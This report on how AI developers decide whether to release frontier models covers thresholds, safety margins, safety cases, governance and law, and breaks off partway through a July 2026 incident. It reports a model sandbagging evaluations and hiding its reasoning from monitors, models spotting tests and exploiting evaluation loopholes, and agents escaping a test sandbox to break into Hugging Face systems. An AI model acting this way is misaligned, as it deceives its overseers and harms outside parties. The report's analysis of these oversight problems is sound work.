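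Developers had made little use of risk thresholds by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how likely such harm must be before it holds a model back.

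*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes making risk estimates more usable with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts can update the whole estimate when they learn something about one link, such as how many attackers have access to a model. The paper also warns that the estimates are useless unless someone has tied them to a decision, such as restricting a release.

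### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes thresholds part of a legal regime. Companies can sign the code as one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models.

A company that signs must divide each major risk into tiers and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may add other measures, including estimates of risk. It must also forecast when one of its models will reach the next tier, which gives engineers a date to work towards.

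The company may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but must do so beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. A company can still revise its framework, which weakens this protection, but it has to record what it changed and why.

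When applying its criteria, the company must leave a safety margin between the measured value and the limit. The margin has to allow for abilities the model gains after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything it can do, and safeguards that users get around. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk.

A developer could use its own records to decide how large a safety margin it needs. The invented company tests hacking on 20 browser flaws and considers 10 successful attacks dangerous. If new prompting techniques have usually added 2 successes to its models' scores after release, and further training adds another 2 before the next test, the company should act when a model scores 6. If it needs its safeguards to block 95 of 100 harmful requests, it could set the requirement at 98.

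A safety margin lowers the limit, so it also holds back a larger number of harmless models, as in the earlier example of 50 models. METR worried about the same problem in 2023, writing that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often have no safety margin. A developer without one implicitly assumes that its test is exact and that the model will not improve.

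### Adding up different risks

The Code requires the overall risk to be acceptable, but nobody has worked out how to combine the separate risks of an AI system into an overall one. American regulators once limited the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would have failed under the old rule, but it passes under the new one because the total is 90.

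The regulators could add these risks because they had expressed them in the same unit. An AI developer has to combine possible deaths from a biological attack, money lost to hackers, and damage to people's privacy or trust. It could give each a weight and add them up, but the weights would be moral judgements, and some of the harms have no agreed measure. Ziosi and colleagues describe another method, in which a company may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. They regard it as an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

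A developer that sets a separate limit for each danger doesn't have to weight the dangers against each other, but the total risk can grow unnoticed. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each of five independent ways, and the limit for each is just above 1 per cent. The model passes every test, but its chance of causing at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. The developer could add a second limit for the total, at least for dangers that it can express as a probability of catastrophe.

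Risk can also build up across releases and companies. Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If each new model may add half a percentage point, ten releases can add five points without any developer breaking its limit. Koessler and colleagues worry about a similar effect when a company includes competitors' future models in its baseline, since every company could then justify recklessness by expecting it of the others. No company can fix this through its own threshold, because the total depends on what all of them release.

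### Does passing the test justify release?

Even with one danger and a clear limit, a developer needs to know what a passing score is worth. Suppose that 20 per cent of models like the one under test are dangerous. The test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and clears 90 per cent of the safe ones. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
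| Pass | 60 | 720 |
| Fail | 140 | 80 |

Of the 780 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 7.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous release again loses 20 times as much as a safe one gains, release is worthwhile only when that chance is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent, so a pass does not justify release. A company that released every model that passed would gain 720 units and lose 1,200, and would do better to release none of them.

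If the test caught 90 per cent of dangerous models, only 20 of them would pass. A model that passed would have a 20/740, or 2.7 per cent, chance of being dangerous, which would justify release. With everything else unchanged, the test has to catch at least 82 per cent of dangerous models to justify release.

In general, the odds that a model is dangerous after passing the test are the odds beforehand multiplied by (1 − *d*)/*c*, where *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *c* is the share of safe ones that it clears. Here, the odds after passing are 0.25 × 0.3/0.9, or about 0.083. Release is worthwhile when these odds are below 1 divided by the cost ratio, here 1/20 or 0.05.

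The same test score can thus justify one release and not another. If only 10 per cent of models were dangerous, which might be true of small updates to an existing model, the odds that a model was dangerous after passing would be about 0.037, and release would be justified. For a much larger model of a new kind, the odds of danger before testing could be far higher. A rule with one pass mark for both does not account for this difference.

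A test has to catch a much larger share of dangerous models when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a dangerous release did 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one did good, the test would have to catch more than 99.6 per cent of them. No developer can show that its test is that reliable, so in such cases the decision has to rest on something besides the score, such as safeguards that work even if the model is dangerous.

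Of the 220 models that fail, 140 (64 per cent) are dangerous. Releasing all 220 would break even only if safeguards cut the harm from each dangerous release by 97 per cent, from 20 to about 0.57 (80/140).

A second test can help if it does not miss the same dangerous models as the first. If it were as good as the first and its errors were independent, a model that passed both would have a 2.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as with the 90 per cent test. But if the second test caught only a fifth of the dangerous models that the first had missed, the chance would be 6.9 per cent, still too high for release. The company would also have held back nearly twice as many safe models as the first test alone would have, for a very small improvement.

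A company with a mediocre test can also lower the limit. In the example of 50 models, a limit of 10 successful attacks let through 3 dangerous models and 35 harmless ones, so 7.9 per cent of the models that passed were dangerous. With a limit of 6, only 1 of the 27 models that passed was dangerous, or 3.7 per cent. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, the company is justified in releasing the models that pass the stricter limit, even though that limit delays more harmless models.

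### When tests miss what a model can do

Nobody knows the real values of these inputs. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, testers would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous. The share of future models that will be dangerous is a guess. The cost ratio is a value judgement, and the company that makes this judgement gains from a release while other people bear most of the harm.

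The detection rate is probably lower than testers would like, because a model may have abilities that a test fails to draw out. It may do badly with one set of instructions and well with another, or improve after a little extra training or with better tools. Karnofsky recommends giving skilled researchers the time and money to get the best performance they can from the model. Models also sometimes score higher than their abilities warrant because they have memorised the answers.

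A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which staff pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring systems that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra was able to underperform in evaluations without detection. It also controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and was less likely to put incriminating information there.

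OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so this is evidence of what it can do rather than what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the previous model. It also scored high enough on hacking for OpenAI to place it at the Critical level, so it did not hide all of that skill. But a threshold rule relies on low scores to show that a model is safe, and a low score is weaker evidence of safety when the model could have produced it deliberately.

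Bengio and colleagues found that, by early 2026, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a third of dangerous models hide their abilities and always pass, while the test still catches 70 per cent of the others. The test catches only 47 per cent of dangerous models overall, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 7.7 to 12.9 per cent. Repeating the test would not catch the models that hide their abilities, because they would pass again.

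A developer could get at least a partial detection rate by training copies of a model to conceal a known ability, mixing them with ordinary copies, and counting how many of the altered copies its testers identify without being told which they are. That rate might not apply to a model that had learned to hide an ability in some other way, but it would be better than an assumed figure. Testers could also compare a model's scores with what it does in everyday use inside the company, where it should be less likely to behave as though it were being tested.

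Karnofsky accepted in 2024 that testers would probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability. A rule can allow for this by treating a model with an unclear test result as if it had the capability, as OpenAI has sometimes done, but more harmless models then need safeguards. As unclear results become common, the rule depends less on the capability test and more on how well the safeguards work, which is one reason some developers now write safety cases.

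### What do experts think of thresholds?

The fullest evidence on expert opinion comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to say how far they agreed with 98 statements. 166 experts took part, though not all answered every question.

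Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several types for different purposes, so that crossing one might lead to closer study of a model and crossing another might stop its release. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Most current thresholds fall short of this because developers write them and usually run the tests.

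The experts were particularly concerned about conflicts of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk, knowingly or not, to stay below its limit. They also recognised that capability tests and risk estimates are both unreliable. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. They also disagreed about using the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but also easy to game. However, they widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

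The survey may overstate support for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. Some participants still raised doubts because it is hard to measure anything reliably. The answers also date from 2024, before the findings on Astra gave people another reason to distrust a low score.

Most participants thought a company whose model crosses a threshold should say so publicly and inform the main people concerned, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

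## How do templates guide release decisions that people still make?

When a threshold does not settle whether to release a model, a company can still fix in advance what people must do before they decide. It may require them to write an argument that the model is safe, report on its dangers separately from its safeguards, or withhold their overall opinion until the end. These people still make the decision, so it also matters who they are and who can overrule them.

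### Arguing that a system is safe

In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Until then, Britain had regulated offshore platforms mainly through detailed rules and inspections. Since the 1990s, each operator has had to write a safety case arguing that it has found the major hazards and controls them. The regulator must accept the safety case before the platform may operate, which shifts the burden of proof to the operator. In AI, a safety case fails if nobody can explain why the model is safe, even if no test flags the model and it would therefore get past a threshold.

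A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A good one also states what could make the claim false. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an argument of this kind about models that might act against their developer's wishes. One of its eight main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Roughly, this would mean that a model had seriously harmful aims in most situations and nobody had noticed. Anthropic supports the claim with four smaller ones:

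| What the smaller claim rests on | How likely Anthropic considers the fault on that basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four kinds of evidence is enough on its own to show that a fault is "very unlikely", so the main claim depends on how they combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such a fault is 20 per cent before anyone looks, and that each kind of evidence is twice as likely to look reassuring for a sound model as for a faulty one. If all four look reassuring and are independent, the odds of a fault fall from 1:4 to 1:64, a chance of about 1.5 per cent. But if all four look reassuring for the same reason, they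 count as one, and the odds fall only to 1:8, a chance of about 11 per cent. Readers of any safety case can therefore ask how much its pieces of evidence have in common.

Anthropic lists several doubts of its own: models might have stronger hidden abilities than staff believe, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than staff think. A model that recognises tests could make more than one kind of evidence unreliable. An executive who saw only a test score would have no reason to consider these doubts.

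### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

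Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the format is partly at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports that conclusion and explain away the rest, so they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Leveson also complained that writers on safety cases mostly gave opinions or explained how to prepare one, without data on whether the method worked.

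Defenders can reply that the Nimrod team did the job badly, and that a careful reader could have found the open hazards. Haddon-Cave kept the method but wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", make them short and easy to understand, and have them written in-house. Newer versions of the method also try to meet Leveson's objection. Assurance 2.0, for example, requires a negative account as well as a positive one. Writers must look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and say what doubt remains.

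This reply answers the complaint about format better than the one about motive. A company with a launch date can list its defeaters and then dismiss them. AI developers also have their own reason to assume a system is "safe anyway", since earlier models caused no catastrophe. Anthropic uses that track record as one of its four supports, but it also warns that models may change suddenly with scale. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the main claim would still hold without the track record.

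A safety case can also be sound while the person who relies on it doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about this because companies are deciding faster and using AI to write more of the documents. In the past, people had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it. Now a model can write one that reads well even if nobody understands the system. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that an executive has understood the assessment.

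Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement". In it, the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, the system and the safety argument well enough, lists what they don't understand, and says whether it matters. Others then test whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

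Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics firm that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger was that the agent might scheme against the firm. They challenged the claim that the firm could shut the agent down in time. Staff might respond slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the claim was still in force, and bad code might already be in robots that customers had bought, which shutting down the agent wouldn't fix. The exercise changed the imaginary firm's system as well as its paperwork, which is a good sign. But the researchers didn't try their tests of understanding on anyone, so it is unknown whether a busy chief executive would take such a test or pass it.

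### What OpenAI and Anthropic must write down

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Separating the two makes it harder to play down a dangerous ability because the safeguards seem good. If the danger is that the model itself might misbehave, staff can use the Safeguards Report to argue, for example, that the model is unable to carry out tasks on its own. This makes the report closely similar to a safety case.

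Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model at the time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what each report must contain. Staff explain how they chose the threats to study, then give the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the protections in place and how well those work. They estimate the remaining risk from each threat, then assess the overall risk. They must also say whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

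Executives have a lot of freedom in weighing benefits against risks, because Anthropic doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given level of risk. The template limits this freedom in one respect by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If Anthropic relies on that comparison, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

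In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last one, including temporary changes. It must revisit certain decisions to use models internally between reports and say whether they still look reasonable given what it has since learned. Such a review would have helped at NASA, where each flight review started from the last safe return. Looking back this way works only if staff are willing to write that a colleague's decision looks bad in hindsight.

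The schedule leaves a gap between the report and the decisions. A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report covers the situation on 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this delay long at the current pace. Anthropic partly fills the gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days after recognising this to publish an analysis, so staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

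GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting. Outside review is the obvious remedy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though that doesn't show the risk was high. METR could criticise the reasoning because Anthropic had written it out, whereas a threshold rule would have given METR only a score to check.

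Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusion. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company, has also been able to demand a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust had not demanded one for the August report.

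The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, the individuals may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff, and the trust must approve the choice. The timing is weaker, because the reviewers' criticism will often come too late to affect the decision they are reviewing, though it can improve the next one. The executives have normally approved the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week after that, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says that it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and trust consider the report.

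### A government form

Governments use templates too, usually to decide whether a public body should use an AI system. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tested one in its *Pilot Australian Government AI Assurance Framework* (2024). An official first rates the risks of a proposed use by likelihood and consequence. If every risk is low and a more senior official agrees, the assessment can end there. Otherwise, staff answer a longer set of questions about matters such as fairness, reliability, privacy, and how people can challenge a decision that affects them.

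A governance body inside the agency then reviews the answers. It may accept medium risks, recommend ways to reduce them, or advise against going ahead. If any high risk remains, the agency must consider seeking an outside review. The form doesn't forbid a high-risk project, and an agency that considers an outside review and decides against one has followed the procedure.

This is a sensible way to avoid spending weeks assessing a tool that summarises meeting notes. An AI developer could use a similar filter to separate minor updates from models that need a full assessment. But the filter gives staff a reason to rate their own projects as low risk, because they can then skip the longer form. It also relies on a risk matrix, with all the faults that Cox described. An agency could check for underrated projects by having someone else re-rate a random sample of those that stopped at the first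 stage.

### Delaying the overall verdict

The order in which people consider the evidence can matter as much as the questions they answer. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a "mediating assessments protocol" for large one-off decisions such as buying a company. The leaders first agree on a short list of assessments that the decision depends on. Staff then make each assessment from the facts, as independently of the others as possible. The leaders discuss the assessments one at a time, and nobody gives an overall opinion until they have finished.

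The protocol is meant to prevent people from forming an early impression and fitting the remaining evidence to it. Suppose the chief executive opens the release meeting for a new model by saying that it looks ready. The security team's report that the model's weights are poorly protected may then sound like a detail to fix after the launch. If the participants have to rate the protection of the weights before anyone may mention the launch, they are more likely to consider the report fairly.

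Kahneman had used the same idea in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he redesigned the interviews for recruits. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each one before starting the next. The total predicted recruits' later performance much better than the old interviews had. Kahneman also let interviewers close their eyes afterwards and give an overall score by intuition, and this score was about as accurate as the total. So intuition became useful once interviewers had looked at each trait separately.

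The evidence from interviews supports using the protocol on AI releases only indirectly, because the army could check its predictions against thousands of recruits. However, the protocol takes few resources and doesn't require a score for the overall risk. A developer could ask separate people to assess what a model can do, how reliable the tests were, how well the safeguards block misuse and how quickly the company could withdraw the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports already put the analysis of each threat before the overall assessment, but people may not have thought in that order, especially if the launch date was set before anyone started writing.

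### Who decides?

All these documents go to somebody with the power to ignore them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that power is arranged as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the assessment | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with feedback from colleagues |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No standing group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
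| What the board does | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | Receives the decision, and must approve in one special case |
| Who outside the company must agree | Nobody | Nobody, apart from the trust in that special case |

Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This adds a check where the company is most tempted to proceed, since it can nearly always find a rival that takes more risk. But somebody has to decide whether the comparison played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, is also one of the two people whose decision would go to the board. Anthropic handles redactions better, because the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each declare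 a report significantly redacted. It could let any of the four trigger the special approval as well.

The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts and makes sure that the safety work has enough resources. Anthropic's policy doesn't set out what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, so an outsider can't tell whether the officer can veto a model or only advise the chief executive. In a real disagreement, the outcome would probably depend as much on how secure the officer's job is as on the policy's wording.

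Other staff have some ways to object. At least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions, and employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. These arrangements come from version 3.4 of the policy, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

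Companies elsewhere give the power to decide to different bodies. At the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. G42, in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board of its responsible AI officers, head of technology risk and chief lawyer. Google DeepMind named three councils in an earlier version of its framework but later replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The change may have made no difference inside the company, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which bodies are responsible.

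### How much do the published procedures commit companies to?

These details about Naver, G42 and Google DeepMind come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

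The companies did much better on their protocols for deciding whether a model may go ahead. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent, and Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75. They had described who decides and on what basis. The results were worse for the things that would make such a decision hard to bend:

| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | 10 of 12 companies scored 50 per cent or more |
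| A policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | The best four scored 50 per cent |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 7 of 12 scored 10 per cent or less |
| A risk committee at management level | Median of 0 |
| A clearly defined limit on acceptable risk | All scored below 25 per cent |

Most companies have told the public how they will decide whether to release a model, but not much about what would make them refuse to release it. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let executives follow the procedure fully and still release the model. The frameworks also do little to identify unknown kinds of risk. Nine companies scored zero on this and none scored above 10 per cent, so staff could fill in every section of the template and still miss a new threat.

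SaferAI's scores are a limited guide to safety. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a short document would score worse than a careless one with a long document. xAI, for instance, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, and it scored Anthropic on a version since replaced. More importantly, the researchers deliberately gave firm commitments higher marks than discretionary ones. The scores therefore measure how tightly companies have bound themselves on paper, and can't be used to tell whether tighter commitments lead to better releases.

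### A named owner and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to state publicly who can stop a model. In October 2026 they specified that this statement should name the person who is responsible for the decision and give the date when the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else can check. A description of a committee would not be enough. Independent observers should also have watched somebody use or test the power to stop a model, and a company where that has never happened should say so.

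Under the templates, the company would keep a record of each important decision, starting before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. It would also include the name of anyone who overrides a warning. The challenger's name would stay confidential, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished, and the challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the release. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because a release can be almost inevitable by the time anyone meets to discuss it.

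Naming an owner for a release decision could make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. They would therefore have reviewers judge how the owner made the decision rather than the outcome. An owner who disclosed the evidence and answered a warning in writing would have a defence even if the model later caused harm. That is fair, but it also rewards good record-keeping, so reviewers would have to check whether the written answer dealt adequately with the warning.

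They prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge, which is a clever choice. An outsider learns little from how often a company stops a model, because many stops could result from alert supervisors or careless engineers. Suppose that a company records 40 decisions in a year and staff challenge 12 of them. If executives change none of the 12, the challenges look like a formality. If executives change five, dissent evidently had some effect. A company could still inflate the figure by staging easy challenges, so someone would have to read a sample of the records.

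They look to bank supervision for a way to let outsiders stop a developer. A bank supervisor's pay doesn't depend on any one bank's goodwill, and the supervisor has the power to act, moving from a question to a warning to an order. They would pay AI supervisors from a fund shared by all the developers and let them halt a short list of things, such as the release of a model above a stated level of capability. A contract could create these powers before any law did. Supervisors may still not use the powers they have. The Swiss regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

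Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" inside the company, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). They can see much more than a reader of a Risk Report can, but the announcement, as CyberScoop describes it, gives them no power to stop anything. The delay shows that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can hold back a release, but it doesn't show that anyone could block a release he wanted.

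Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number shows that a model is safe, and checking needn't take less time than building. But if the checkers fall further behind with each model, the company is starting new models while questions about earlier ones remain unanswered. The developer would therefore say in advance which checks must be complete before it starts the next stage. This would turn part of the template back into a rule, but the rule would cover only the work before the decision, which people would still make. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the theories they draw on proves that their measures would work.

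### What does the law require?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, how they use those assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how they involve outsiders. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The act regulates the procedure but sets no level of risk that would bar a release, so the company still makes the decision.

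A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI's researchers note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Releasing a model with 13 successful attacks plainly breaks a promise to hold back any model with 10, but a prosecutor could do almost nothing with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The fine is also small relative to the largest developers' spending. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing in eleven months.

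New York came closer to dictating the release decision. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, large developers will have to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

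The ban would have been a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court would have had to decide afterwards what was unreasonable. It would have given executives a legal reason to refuse a release, but not a test to apply. The amended law gives them only a list of things to disclose.

In the European Union, a company that signs the Code of Practice promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion, describes how the company reached its decision and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company still chooses the criteria, so the Code doesn't determine the decision either. But the Code requires the company to refuse a release that fails those criteria. The two American laws require this only if the company has promised it in its own framework.

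The EU also has the strongest power to intervene after a release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But a recall cannot retrieve weights that are already public, so the company's own decision whether to release them is still the last effective check.

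## What happened when AI developers reached their own thresholds?

In May 2025, Anthropic became the first to apply its threshold to a model it wanted to release. OpenAI reached its lower level, High, that summer and its upper level, Critical, in August 2026. The thresholds describe abilities that no test measures directly, so staff had to judge whether each model had them, and both companies began to act before they were sure.

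### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model were above it.

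Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 partly by asking people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was about 25 per cent for those who had only the internet and about 63 per cent for those who also had the model. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, so the trial did not prove that the model was over the threshold. But Anthropic could no longer argue, as it had for every earlier model, that the model was clearly below the threshold.

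Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included more than a hundred security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers. Anthropic announced no delay, presumably because the safeguards were ready when the model was, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work.

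Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, roughly staff who could get lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. The narrower standard may be more realistic, since few companies could stop such people. But Anthropic made the change when it had good reason to expect that the standard would soon apply.

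### OpenAI's High ratings

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. In June 2025 OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached that level. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice this kind of help.

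OpenAI used the same reasoning for hacking in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. OpenAI released it with automated monitoring and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users.

The rating started an argument about what OpenAI's own rule required. The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for a model rated High for cyber risk, including protection against the model misbehaving when staff use it on a large scale inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had left this protection out and had therefore broken California's law as well as its own policy. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long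 periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do.

Both readings have some support in the text. The list of safeguards contains no such condition, but the description of the risk beside it says that models able to bypass OpenAI's controls are a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said it had meant to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI therefore chose the less demanding reading of its rule in a document about the model in dispute.

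### Did OpenAI cross its Critical line in July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. AI agents running on both models escaped from the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test. OpenAI later found that the research model had done most of this.

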